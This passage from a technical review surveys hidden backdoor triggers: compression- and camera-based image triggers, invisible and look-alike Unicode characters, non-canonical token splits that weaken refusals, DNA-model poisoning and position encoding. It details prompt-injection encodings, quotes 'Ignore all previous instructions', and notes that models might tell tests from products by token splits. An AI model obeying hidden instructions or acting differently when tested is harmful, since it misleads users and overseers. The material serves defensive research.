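Software other than the attacker's can also trigger such a backdoor. Classifiers poisoned with WebP, another compressed format, responded to JPEG images 86% to 100% of the time. Classifiers poisoned with JPEG responded to WebP images only 41% to 43% of the time on three of the collections, but 97% of the time on traffic signs.

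Duan, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Backdoor Attack via JPEG Compression*, assumed an attacker who controls the whole training process. They adjusted the table of step sizes together with the classifier, so that the classifier learned to respond to JPEG compression in general rather than to one setting. The backdoor worked more than 97.5% of the time at quality 90, where compression is slight, and more than 99% of the time at the lower qualities they tested. A version trained with fixed step sizes responded much less reliably at other qualities. Random noise, a reduced number of colours and the newer JPEG 2000 format did not trigger the backdoor.

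A developer who tested this classifier on uncompressed images would see nothing wrong, but ordinary users could activate the backdoor by sending JPEGs, which would expose it quickly. Duan and colleagues therefore made a version that activates only when an image contains a secret mark and has been compressed.

These attacks depend on a difference between triggered images and clean ones. Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, point out that datasets are often sent as compressed files, so the clean images are compressed too. When they compressed all the images in the same way, Duan's attack had a success rate of 27.1% on small photographs and 28.6% on faces. The rates for an earlier compression-based attack were 23.2% and 30.8%.

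Those rates probably amount to complete failure on faces. In Duan's own experiments, the model assigned about 28.1% of face pictures to the attacker's class even when the backdoor was inactive.

Shared compression still normalizes images only partly. If a pattern has strength 37 in an untouched image, earlier compression with a rounding step of 6 would have changed it to 36, and a step of 16 would have changed it to 32. When the pipeline compresses all three versions with a step of 10, the 37 and the 36 both become 40, so that difference disappears, but the 32 becomes 30 and remains distinguishable.

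Li and colleagues also designed a trigger that compression creates rather than destroys. Some image formats can use more data for one part of a picture than another. The attacker varies the quality in a checkerboard pattern, so that alternate squares keep slightly more fine detail, while clean images have uniform quality. The files are valid, barely larger than normal, and open in unmodified software. When the attack aimed to make the model assign every triggered image to a single class, it succeeded close to 100% of the time in most tests.

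Recompressing the triggered traffic-sign images as JPEGs weakened this attack but did not stop it. With a checkerboard of 8 by 8 squares, the attack still succeeded 88.9% of the time at the default quality of 75 and 73.3% at quality 50. A linear detector trained on examples of this checkerboard was 71.0% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy fell to 60.5% on a coarser checkerboard that was not in its training data.

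### A particular phone as a trigger

Guo and Qian made the camera the trigger, so a classifier gives a false answer whenever the picture comes from one particular phone. The trigger works without any change to the scene or the file. They photographed 12 kinds of object with 10 smartphone models and cut the pictures into 21,500 images.

Relabelling the pictures from one phone worked poorly alone on ResNet-18, a small standard classifier. Guo and Qian suggest that such networks focus on the subject of a picture and overfit when the labels depend on such a faint trace. They therefore trained a separate network to identify the camera, used part of it in a second network that learned the backdoor, and trained ResNet-18 to imitate the second network. They report that this attack succeeded about as often as conventional ones. Their attack requires control over training, whereas Yang's compression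 attack needs only access to some of the data.

Because the phones were all different models, the classifier may have learned to recognize a manufacturer's image processing rather than the defects of one handset. In that case, the backdoor would respond to photos from any phone of the same model. If the phone were popular, the backdoor would affect many people without any action by the attacker, but someone would also be more likely to discover it.

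If an encoder already represents a trace, that trace could serve as a trigger even if the encoder stays frozen, as with the typewriter click in speech models. Image-and-caption encoders are therefore the obvious place to try a camera trigger, and the attack might not need Guo and Qian's elaborate training. None of these backdoor experiments used such an encoder, so it is unknown how easily the attack would work on one.

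Developers can check for a simple compression trigger by saving test images at several quality settings and comparing the model's answers. This check would probably expose Yang and colleagues' backdoors and the basic version of Duan's. It could easily miss the checkerboard, which depends on uneven quality within a picture. To find a camera trigger, developers would need photographs of the same things from many phones, much like the paired photographs Ramos and colleagues took.

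## Invisible and look-alike characters in text

Text can also differ in ways that people can't see. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes characters that take up no space on screen, as well as letters from different alphabets that look the same. Someone reading "Open the gate." can't tell whether it contains any of these.

Some pipelines delete invisible and look-alike characters, some replace them with an "unknown" symbol, and many pass them to the model unchanged. Models can learn them as triggers, and some models can read instructions written entirely in invisible characters.

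### One sentence and three normalizations

Suppose someone alters the sentence "Open the gate." They replace the "O" with a full-width letter (Ｏ) and the "e" in "the" with the Cyrillic letter е. They also insert a zero-width space, an invisible character that marks where a line may break, in the middle of "gate". The full-width letter looks a little wide, but nobody can see the other two changes. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text as bytes, the sentence grows from 14 bytes to 20.

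The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines two of the relevant normalizations, NFC and NFKC. NFC breaks characters into their parts, puts any accents in a fixed order and recombines them. It merges only spellings that should always look the same, such as the two forms of "é". NFKC, SentencePiece's default, also merges variants that may look different, such as superscript and ordinary digits. A third normalization, NFKC_Casefold, also removes case differences and deletes characters that software normally ignores when displaying text. The Unicode Consortium designed it for comparing identifiers, such as names in program code.

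| Character | NFC | NFKC | NFKC_Casefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-width O | unchanged | ordinary O | ordinary o |
| Cyrillic е | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Zero-width space | unchanged | unchanged | deleted |

All three leave the Cyrillic letter unchanged, because normalization merges different ways of writing the same character, and the Latin and Cyrillic letters are different characters that look alike.

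Variation selectors and tag characters, two other groups of invisible characters, fare like the zero-width space. Variation selectors set which version of the preceding character appears, such as the black-and-white or colour version of an emoji. Tag characters are invisible copies of the basic English letters, digits and punctuation marks. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, they were originally for labelling the language of a text. The consortium later abandoned that use and revived them for certain emoji.

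Software should normalize a prompt after assembling it, because joining two normalized pieces can produce text that is not normalized. If one piece ends in "a" and the next begins with a combining circumflex, NFC changes neither piece, but it would combine the two characters into "â" once the pieces are joined.

### What tokenizers do with unusual characters

BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, uses a tokenizer called WordPiece. The uncased version converts text to lower case and removes accents, so "Résumé" and "resume" become the same input. It also deletes invisible formatting characters such as the zero-width space. It then builds each word from the longest pieces in its vocabulary and replaces any word it can't fully build with a single unknown token.

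If the vocabulary contains neither the full-width o nor the Cyrillic е, the altered sentence becomes two unknown tokens followed by "gate" and a full stop. The model then produces the same output whichever two words were there, but it can easily distinguish the altered sentence from the unaltered one. If the vocabulary contains the Cyrillic letter, the tokenizer can split the altered "the" into "th" and "е" instead.

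Byte-level tokenizers start from the UTF-8 bytes and merge common sequences into longer tokens. The Latin "e" is one byte and the look-alike Cyrillic "е" is two, so their tokens differ. Nearly every character remains distinguishable unless the software normalizes or filters the text first.

Altıntaş and colleagues compared how tokenizers handle the emoji for the Japanese flag, which consists of two special characters standing for J and P. The tokenizers of GPT-4o and Qwen-3 have a token for each character. Llama 3.2's tokenizer falls back on bytes, and those of two older multilingual models, XGLM and mBERT, produce unknown tokens. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that tokenizers typically preserve variation selectors too, encoding each of the 256 selectors as its own fixed block of several tokens.

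### The unknown token as a trigger

The unknown token made look-alike letters, or homographs, an effective trigger. In *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT to detect abusive comments. In 3% of the training data, they replaced a few letters with look-alikes from a Unicode Consortium list and labelled the comments harmless. The detector then classified abusive comments containing such letters as harmless, but worked as well as before on ordinary text.

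Replacing only the first letter of a comment worked 83.7% of the time, and replacing the first three worked 98.7% of the time. With three letters replaced, poisoning 87 comments, or 0.3% of the training data, was enough for a 97.9% success rate.

If one look-alike always turned its word into the unknown token, replacing more letters of the same word would add nothing. The tokenizer's vocabulary may have included some of the look-alikes, in which case replacing three letters instead of one made an unknown token more likely. Three replaced letters can also span two short words.

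A byte-level model would receive the same trigger as an unusual sequence of ordinary tokens. It could still learn the trigger, but the backdoor might behave differently. BERT's tokenizer converts all look-alikes outside its vocabulary to the same token, so an attacker can train with one and use another, and a rare emoji might set off the backdoor by accident. A byte-level model receives different tokens for different look-alikes, so it could learn to respond to only one, and someone testing it with another would miss the backdoor.

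### Invisible characters in training data

An attacker can poison a model with invisible characters only if the characters survive until training. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2025) tested 130 invisible characters, and all of them survived posting on LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub. PDF files preserved at most 20. The researchers also rebuilt six standard pipelines for cleaning web text. Five removed none of the characters and the sixth removed seven, although some pipelines might discard the whole document as low quality.

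The researchers wanted to help writers prove that a company had trained a model on their work. They put an invisible cue and an invisible reply into documents, fine-tuned models on those documents, and then gave the models the cue. Single characters had worked poorly in early tests, so the researchers used groups of four.

When 40 of 1,000 documents were marked, two open models produced the right reply in 28% to 88% of attempts, depending on the model and the kind of text. They never produced the matching reply in more than 100,000 attempts with cues absent from the training data. This is technically a backdoor with a benign purpose, and a person reading the conversation would see neither the trigger nor the response.

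Invisible characters could also be evaluation cues. For example, researchers might copy test prompts from web pages that contain invisible characters, while most users type their own prompts.

### Instructions in invisible text

A model may also follow invisible text without poisoning, if it can work out what the text spells. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested this with 30 trivia questions. Each contained an invisible instruction, such as "Reply VIOLET", to give a particular wrong answer.

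One encoding writes each character as eight binary digits, using a zero-width space for 0 and a zero-width non-joiner for 1. The non-joiner is an invisible character that keeps neighbouring letters from connecting. "R" is 01010010, so it becomes eight invisible characters, and "Reply VIOLET" becomes 96. The other encoding replaces each character with its tag counterpart, so the same message takes only 12 characters. Tags should be easier to decode from bytes, because all tag letters begin with the same three bytes and differ only in the fourth.

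There were four hint conditions:

- no hint;
- a system prompt that named the characters and mentioned a hidden instruction;
- a system prompt that also explained how to decode it;
- the same explanation, with hidden text that began "Ignore all previous instructions".

Graves ran every condition with and without a tool for running Python code, and collected 8,308 replies in all. A reply counted as following the hidden instruction only if it gave the hidden answer and left out the correct one. The table shows averages over both encodings and all four hint conditions.

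| Model | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The high averages come from the conditions with hints. No model followed more than 1.1% of the instructions without hints or Python, or more than 11% with Python alone. With Python and a hint, Claude Opus 4 followed every plain instruction written in Unicode tag characters, but only 48% to 68% of those in zero-width characters. Under the same conditions, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the plain instructions in zero-width characters and almost none of those in tag characters.

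An attacker who controls only a web page or document can't put hints in the system prompt, so the figures without hints are the relevant ones for that attacker. As Graves points out, the figures with hints measure whether models can decode invisible text when asked to. Those figures are more relevant to an attacker who can also influence the prompt, for instance by writing the description of a tool the model uses.

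Graves also reports that "Ignore all previous instructions" made Claude Sonnet 4 more obedient, at 59.6% compared with 43.7% for plain instructions. But the 43.7% appears to include the condition without hints, where the model nearly always ignored the instruction. That condition can have averaged at most about 6% with and without Python. If all three plain conditions had equally many trials, the two with hints averaged at least

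(3 × 43.7% − 6%) / 2 ≈ 62.5%.

The phrase probably had little effect on Sonnet's compliance or reduced it slightly, but it clearly made Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 less compliant.

### Receiving, decoding and obeying

For a model to follow hidden instructions, the characters must reach it, and it must decode them and act on the decoded text. A low score in Graves's test could come from a failure at any of these steps.

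Even Python and full decoding rules hardly helped GPT-5.2 read tags, which suggests that the characters didn't reach it in usable form. Graves suspects the tokenizer, but a filter in OpenAI's software is more likely, because a byte-level tokenizer could make tags harder to decode but would not erase them.

Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026), in *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, infer that ChatGPT has such a filter. To help teachers catch students who paste assignments into chatbots, they used tag characters to hide an instruction for the chatbot to add a particular code and a reminder about academic honesty. GPT-4 models followed the instruction, but the latest GPT-5 models never did.

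They rate Claude 3 to 4 and several versions of Gemini as obeying in all 12 trials without a hint, although the ratings draw partly on other people's reports. Graves found that Claude models almost never obeyed without hints or Python. One likely reason is that "Reply VIOLET" contradicts the visible question, while a request to add a reminder does not. A model that decoded "Reply VIOLET" but answered the question correctly would count as not following it. Graves's low figures are therefore weak evidence that models can't read tags unaided.

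Aiersilan and colleagues attribute the failure of Llama 3 and Llama 4 Scout to tokenizers that lose the tag characters. This is doubtful for Llama 3, because a tokenizer that falls back on bytes for an unfamiliar emoji should do the same for tags. The model may have received the characters but been unable to decode them. Comparing the token IDs for a prompt with and without tags would show whether the tokenizer keeps them.

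When Aiersilan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 in August 2026, it decoded the hidden text but refused to follow the instructions in it. It alerted the user to the hidden characters and summarized the instructions. A test that only looked for the code would have scored it the same as a model that had never received the hidden text.

### Filtering and its costs

A filter that deletes invisible characters before tokenization makes a text marked with them identical to the unmarked version. A developer can block a backdoor that depends on these characters by filtering either the training data or the live inputs, because the backdoor works only if the trigger appears in both.

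Deleting invisible characters works better than replacing them, because a replacement symbol could itself serve as a trigger. The deletion should happen before any safety check. If a program searches for "password" before deleting a zero-width space from the middle of it, the search misses the word and lets it through.

Character filtering also has to cover web pages and files, including those the model's own code opens. Otherwise the model could run a program that decodes a file's hidden text and returns it in ordinary letters, which no character filter would catch.

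Many languages need these characters. Persian uses the non-joiner to control how letters connect, and Indian scripts use it and its counterpart, the zero-width joiner, to select letter forms. Thai, Khmer and Burmese don't put visible spaces between words, so they can use the zero-width space to mark word boundaries. Variation selectors preserve distinctions between forms of some Chinese characters that normalization would otherwise erase. Many emoji also depend on invisible characters. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales each consist of a black flag followed by tag characters, so a filter that deletes all tags turns all three into the same black flag.

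Normalization can damage text too. NFKC turns 10⁵ into 105, and the Unicode Consortium warns that it "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". NFKC_Casefold merges the German words "Maße" (dimensions) and "Masse" (mass). Applied to source code, either can change the text a program is supposed to display. If a programmer asks a model to find hidden characters in a file, deleting them first makes the task impossible. Deleting them would also have prevented Claude Opus 5's warning, so the software should tell the user what it deleted.

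Graves recommends targeting the patterns that hidden messages use. A filter could delete tag characters unless they are part of a recognized flag emoji, and delete long runs of zero-width characters but keep a single non-joiner in a Persian word. This would remove hidden sentences and leave ordinary text mostly unchanged. However, a single non-joiner would still get through, and that could be enough to trigger a backdoor.

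Telling the model to ignore instructions in pasted text also helps. In Aiersilan and colleagues' tests on three Grok and Gemini models, the models followed the hidden instruction in 18 of 18 trials without this warning and in 2 of 17 with it. When they had the model restate the assignment and pasted the restatement into a new conversation, the hidden instruction never worked, because the restatement contained no tag characters.

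Look-alike letters are harder to filter. A program could use the Unicode Consortium's list to replace each one with its ordinary counterpart, but doing this everywhere would garble Russian and Greek. Replacing them only in words that mix alphabets would catch the altered "the", but would miss "расе", four Cyrillic letters that look like "pace". It would also turn the Greek ν in hν, a physicist's notation for the energy of a photon, into a "v". Li, Liu and colleagues suggest a spelling checker, but warn that it is slow and can delete look-alikes that belong in a formula.

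## One text split into tokens in different ways

Invisible characters change a text's bytes, so a program can find them. But two texts with identical bytes can still be different inputs to a model, because most words can be split into tokens in more than one way.

A text's canonical tokenization is the sequence of tokens that a tokenizer normally produces for it. Any other token sequence that spells the same text is non-canonical. A reader sees the same text either way, but the model receives different token IDs. Models understand non-canonical input surprisingly well, at least in English, although it affects their refusals more than their understanding.

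### Counting the splits

A four-letter word such as "time" has three gaps between its letters, and each gap may or may not be a cut. If every run of letters in the word is a token, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to split it:

- time
- t + ime, ti + me, tim + e
- t + i + me, t + im + e, ti + m + e
- t + i + m + e

Each extra letter doubles the number of possible splits, so a word of n letters has up to 2ⁿ⁻¹. Real vocabularies lack many of the pieces, but most sentences can still be split in an enormous number of ways. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports averages for several South Asian languages. A Gujarati sentence has on average about 10⁶⁰ valid tokenizations under the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3, but only about 13 under that of Alibaba's Qwen3, which already cuts Gujarati almost into single characters.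 Many Armenian sentences have only one valid tokenization under Qwen3, so the choice of split can't carry a hidden cue in those sentences.

### Who can change the split

Most people send a model text, and the provider's software tokenizes it the same way every time. A sender who wants to choose the split has to supply the token numbers directly. Wolf and colleagues point out that this is possible with downloadable models and with services that accept token numbers. Such a service could convert incoming tokens back to text and retokenize it, which would make the model exactly invariant to the sender's choice of split.

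Someone who distributes a model could also tamper with its tokenizer. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models*, showed that an altered tokenizer can change how a model treats chosen words without retraining. Comparing the tokenizer's files with the original developer's would expose the change.

Unusual splits also occur without an attacker, because models write one token at a time and don't always choose the canonical tokens. Geh, Zhang and colleagues, in *Where is the signal in [token,iza,tion] space?*, cite the rare word "Hypnopaturist". Gemma's tokenizer splits it into "Hyp", "nop", "atu" and "rist". When the model writes the word, it has a 99.5% probability of using "Hyp", "no", "patu" and "rist" instead.

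If software saves such a reply as text and tokenizes it again, the model gets back different tokens from the ones it wrote. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post about software for running language models, explains that a program training an AI agent may then use tokens the agent never produced. vLLM now lets developers request the exact token numbers to avoid this. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* explains that the problem occurs because several token sequences can decode to the same string.

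In principle, a model could therefore use the split to tell a test system from a product. If the test system kept an agent's exact tokens and the product saved its replies as text, rare words from earlier in a conversation would sometimes be split differently in the two systems. Most conversations would contain few such words, however.

Saving only the text can also mislead researchers. A commenter on the LessWrong post *weird re tokenization symmetries and compression research* built a small model that appeared to add three-digit numbers in a single step, which it was too small to do. The model had written the answer one digit at a time, but when software tokenized the text again, it used the canonical tokenization, which combined the digits into a single token and hid the steps.

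### How well models read unusual splits

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three models fine-tuned to follow instructions on 20 benchmarks. They split each prompt into tokens either at random or character by character. The table shows how much of its normal performance each model kept on average.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
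| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models that did best on normal text also lost the least performance when the text was split in unusual ways. All three models did better when they could write an answer freely than when they had to pick an option immediately. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model writing freely benefits from its own output, which consists of normal tokens even when the prompt does not.

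An unusual split can even improve a model's accuracy. Llama-3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". Grouping them from the right, as people do with commas, raised the model's accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting program code into single characters raised the model's accuracy at choosing the right description of the code from 68.6% to 82.9%. These gains show that the model is not completely unaffected by how text is split.

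This robustness seems to depend on instruction tuning. Before it, OLMo-2 and Llama responded to prompts split into single characters with text full of errors such as "Yoou" and "haviin", although some replies showed that the model had understood the question. Zheng and colleagues think models treat unusual splits as misspellings. A model that has only learned to continue text imitates the supposed mistakes, while an instruction-tuned model handles the prompt and its reply as separate turns and writes normally.

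In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how three models read single characters by comparing the models' internal vectors with the vectors for whole tokens. They counted a token as recovered if it was among the five closest matches at any position in the text. At the best layer, Gemma-2-9B recovered about 96% of the original tokens, Llama-3.2-3B 56% to 71%, and Qwen2.5-7B 51% to 55%. Removing the recovered tokens' directions from the vectors, starting in the early layers, made the models' answers much worse. Blocking the early layers from combining characters of the same token reduced both recovery and accuracy.

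The recovery score is a poor guide to which model copes best, though. On a set of easy science questions, Qwen lost only 2.3 percentage points when the text was split into single characters, while Llama lost 35.8 despite recovering more tokens. This may be partly because Llama recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers. Most of the rest appeared in later layers, where removing them no longer made much difference to its answers.

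A model can recover the words from an unusual token split and still be only partly invariant to the split. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, followed OLMo-2-7B through its initial training and measured how far an unusual split moved the vector at the end of a programming prompt. In most layers, this distance shrank a lot during training but never reached zero. In the last layer it grew, perhaps partly because the final step rescales the vectors.

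The results for English also don't hold in every language. Ghosh and Jyothi tested three instruction-tuned models in 27 languages. With random splits, Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 23.7% of its normal performance, Qwen3-8B 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B 9.9%. Losses tended to be larger in languages whose words normally take more tokens.

Longer inputs do not fully explain these losses. In one comparison, Ghosh and Jyothi used only unusual splits that were at most 5% longer than the canonical ones. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian, but only from 88.0% to 87.9% in English. A developer who tests only in English could miss most of a model's sensitivity to splits.

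### Understanding a request and refusing it

Benchmark scores miss small effects because an answer can become less likely and still be correct. Wolf and colleagues measured how well OLMo-2-7B, before instruction tuning, predicted the continuation of a sentence after they split one token into two. They tried all 526 possible single splits in twenty sentences and recorded the change in the continuation's negative log-probability, in nats.

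The median change was 0.11 nats, which lowers the continuation's probability by about 10%. The continuation became more likely for 39.2% of splits. Splitting "river" into "riv" and "er" in "The river had carved a deep canyon over" caused the largest change, 4.02 nats, which made the continuation about 56 times less likely.

Among the splits that made prediction harder, the top tenth accounted for a third of the total increase. These splits were hard to predict. The sentence a split appeared in explained 17.9% of the variation in the effect, and adding seven properties of the split, such as the token's length and rarity, raised this only to 21.0%. Instruction tuning also changed which positions were sensitive, so a split that does little in one version of a model may matter in the next.

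Wolf and colleagues made up to 20 splits in each of sixteen sentences, and the continuation became harder to predict in all of them. Each further split had a larger effect than the last in nine sentences and a smaller effect in four.

Some unusual splits also make a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. To see what changes inside the model, Wolf and colleagues trained two linear probes on the instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B, using normally tokenized prompts. One separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the other sorts harmful requests into six topics. The team then applied both probes to 63 other harmful requests.

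| How the request reaches the model | Recognized as harmful | Topic identified |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical tokenization | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random splits | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Splits that weaken refusals | 31.7% | 58.7% |

Always guessing the most common topic would be right 35% of the time. The splits that weaken refusals hide a request's harmfulness much more than random splits do, but they don't hide its topic any more than random splits do. The 1.6-point difference in the last column comes from a single request.

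This contrast is partly a selection effect. A model can give a useful harmful answer only if it has understood the request, so splits that produce such answers have to leave the topic intact. Random splits are not chosen for the answers they produce, but they also damaged the signal of harmfulness more than the topic.

The model was still able to refuse. Wolf and colleagues calculated the average difference between its internal vectors for harmful and harmless requests, then added this difference to its vectors as it responded to 80 requests it had previously answered. It refused 78.7% of them, while adding a random vector of the same size produced no refusals. The method helps explain the failure but would be a poor defence, because it also made the model refuse 55% of harmless prompts.

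### Training a model to ignore the split

Consistency training teaches a model to behave the same way however its prompt is split into tokens. Wolf and colleagues start with two copies of the model and freeze one. The frozen copy receives a prompt in its canonical tokenization and generates a reply. The other copy receives the same prompt in the canonical tokenization and in eight random ones, and is trained to predict each token of the reply with the same probabilities as the frozen copy. To save computation, training uses only the canonical version and the two random versions where the two copies' predictions differ most.

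Only the prompt is split in unusual ways, for a reason that Wolf and colleagues prove mathematically. Write H for entropy, the average uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor. If the model has to predict a text X that software has split at random into tokens T, the lowest possible average loss is

H(X) + H(T | X).

The second term is the uncertainty about the split once the text is known. If the text is "time" and all eight splits are equally likely, it equals the natural logarithm of 8, or about 2.08 nats. Training cannot remove it, because nothing in the text predicts a random choice. The best a model can do is split its own output with the same randomness. In one run that also split the replies, 92% of the model's output tokens were non-canonical, compared with under 0.1% when only the prompts were split.

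If software splits the prompt Z at random and leaves the reply X in canonical tokens, the lowest possible loss is

H(X | Z),

the same as in normal training. A random split of the prompt adds no information about the reply. Suppose the right reply to a question is "Paris" 90% of the time. The best prediction is then 90% for "Paris" whichever way the question is split, so a model can learn to ignore the split without making its predictions any worse.

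The proof assumes that the choice of split does not depend on the reply. Poisoned data would violate this assumption. If an attacker split prompts in an unusual way only when a harmful reply followed, the split would help predict the reply, and training would reward a model for using it.

The proof also concerns the best possible model, and real fine-tuning can still make a model worse. The table shows the results for three instruction-tuned models. The second and third columns give the share of harmful requests that each model answered when the requests were split into tokens in ways that weaken its refusals. The last three columns give the change in benchmark scores, in percentage points.

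| Model | Answered before | Answered after | General knowledge | School mathematics | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 40.0% | 2.0% | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.0% | 0.5% | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.5% | 9.5% | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 |

The unusual splits may not have caused OLMo-2's lower scores. Similar fine-tuning on canonical prompts alone lowered scores by 2.0, 4.2 and 6.7 points on the same three benchmarks, and the model still answered 32.5% of the harmful requests. The losses on the two smaller models are harder to dismiss, especially those in instruction following.

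After training, the original probe classified 92.1% of the specially split requests as harmful, up from 31.7%. The training worked this well only when its prompts were heavily split. OLMo-2 answered 16.5% of the harmful requests after training on prompts 1.28 times their normal length in tokens, compared with 2.0% after training on prompts 3.62 times their normal length. Training on harmless prompts alone had little effect.

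The training also helped with spelling mistakes, which it had not included. When harmful requests contained random wrong letters, the original OLMo-2 gave unsafe answers to 19.5% of them, and the trained model gave none. This fits the idea that models process unusual splits as misspellings.

Training a model to resist one kind of attack can make it more vulnerable to another. After this training, an attack that adds text to a request worked more often on OLMo-2 and Gemma, and its success rate on Gemma rose from 46.5% to 73.5%. A version of the training that matches the two copies' internal vectors at the end of the prompt made both kinds of attack less successful on all three models, but Gemma's score in school mathematics fell by 54.1 points.

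Adding unusual splits to ordinary training doesn't necessarily make a model less sensitive to them. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on English questions, each repeated in 30 tokenizations. Its average accuracy across languages rose from 71.8% to 74.8% on randomly split questions and from 78.3% to 81.8% on normally split ones. The relative gap stayed almost the same, at 8.5% before and 8.6% after. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) reports a substantial improvement for a very small model trained on random splits in both its initial training and its fine-tuning, though its accuracy still fell as the number of splits increased.

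### Triggers made of common tokens

Tokenization also affects which triggers a model can learn when the same text is always split the same way. For example, in *Poisoning the Genome*, Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) planted backdoors in two DNA models, which predict the next letters of a genetic sequence much as a chatbot predicts the next word. After a trigger sequence, the poisoned models were meant to produce a fixed, repetitive string instead of plausible DNA.

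One model, a small version of Evo 2, treats each letter as a token. The other, from the GENERator family, uses six-letter tokens. The three triggers were a TATA box (a short sequence found near the start of many genes), a binding site for the protein CTCF, and a sequence absent from all the training genomes. With about 1% of the training data poisoned, all three worked almost every time in Evo 2. In GENERator, the TATA box never worked, even with 2% poisoned, while the other two worked more than 95% of the time.

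GENERator splits the failed TATA-box trigger, ACGCCTATATAT, into two tokens, ACGCCT and ATATAT. ATATAT is the third most common token in the model's training data, with about 31 million occurrences. The attackers' string followed it only about 27,000 times, or roughly 9 times per 10,000 natural occurrences. The two triggers that worked end in much rarer tokens, with ratios of about 45 and 39 per 10,000. Koilakos and colleagues compare the failed trigger to choosing the word "the" as a trigger in English.

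But the researchers had removed the full trigger, the token pair ACGCCT and ATATAT, from the rest of the training data, so it perfectly predicted the attackers' string. A model that used both tokens could have learned the rule. To see which token mattered, the researchers replaced each one separately and measured how much an unpoisoned model's next prediction changed. Replacing ATATAT changed it 2.8 times as much as replacing ACGCCT. The model apparently relied mostly on ATATAT, the last token, which nearly always preceded ordinary DNA.

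After poisoning, the model assigned the first token of the attackers' string a probability of only about 0.2% following the TATA box, close to its natural level, compared with above 99% following the other two triggers. The model did not learn to use the TATA box, even though it reached the model intact and was a perfect clue in the poisoned data.

The evidence for this explanation is one failed trigger in one model. Evo 2 and GENERator also differ in size, design and training data, so the comparison between them doesn't isolate the tokenizer. Training one model twice on the same data, once with each tokenizer, would be a better test.

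If common final tokens do make triggers hard to learn, an unusual split used as a trigger could be hard to learn too. The sequence "riv" and "er" almost never occurs in ordinary training data, which should make it distinctive, but "er" is a common token that ends many other words. Language models combine neighbouring pieces into words in their early layers, so such a pair may be easier for them to learn than the TATA box was for GENERator, though none of these experiments tested that.

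## Input length and token position as a trigger

Tokenizing the same text differently usually changes its token count, and that count can be a trigger. An attacker who uses length as the trigger doesn't add anything to the input or change its wording. The model misbehaves once the input is long enough, which can happen when an ordinary conversation goes on for a while.

Most open language models represent word order in a way that makes no distinction between a text and the same text with every token shifted by the same number of places. But a longer text also contains larger distances between tokens, and models can learn to respond to those.

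### How a transformer keeps track of order

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which combine information from different tokens through attention. The model computes a query vector and a key vector for each token. It multiplies a token's query by the keys of other tokens to get scores, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of information from those tokens. None of these steps uses the order of the tokens, so a model that did nothing else could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

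Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, proposed rotary position encoding, which supplies the order by rotation. It treats each query and key as a set of arrows in a plane, and turns each arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Write q for the query of a token at position m, k for the key of a token at position n, and Rₘ for the rotation that belongs to position m. Turning two arrows by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged, so

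(Rₘq) · (Rₙk) = q · (Rₙ₋ₘk).

The score depends on position only through the distance n − m. If every token shifts by s places, the distance becomes (n + s) − (m + s), which is still n − m.

For example, suppose an arrow turns 10 degrees per position. The arrows for tokens at positions 3 and 5 turn by 30 and 50 degrees, a difference of 20. If both tokens move 40 positions later, their arrows turn by 430 and 450 degrees, and the difference is still 20.

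This holds in every layer and for any weights, so training cannot teach the model to respond to a uniform shift. In practice, rounding weakens the rule slightly. In *When Precision Meets Position*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) shifted the positions of whole texts in Llama-2-7B and found that the attention weights changed a little when the model used BFloat16, a low-precision number format. The change came mostly from the first token and disappeared at higher precision.

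### Why the model can still tell length

The last token is 49 places from the first in a 50-token text and 99 places away in a 100-token text. Many models use the same special token at the start of every input, so later positions can be measured from it. *Rotary Masked Autoencoders are Versatile Learners* (2025) shows that a model with rotary encoding can compute absolute positions by comparing each token with a fixed token like this one. Image models with rotary encoding similarly get absolute position from the edge of the picture, according to *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026).

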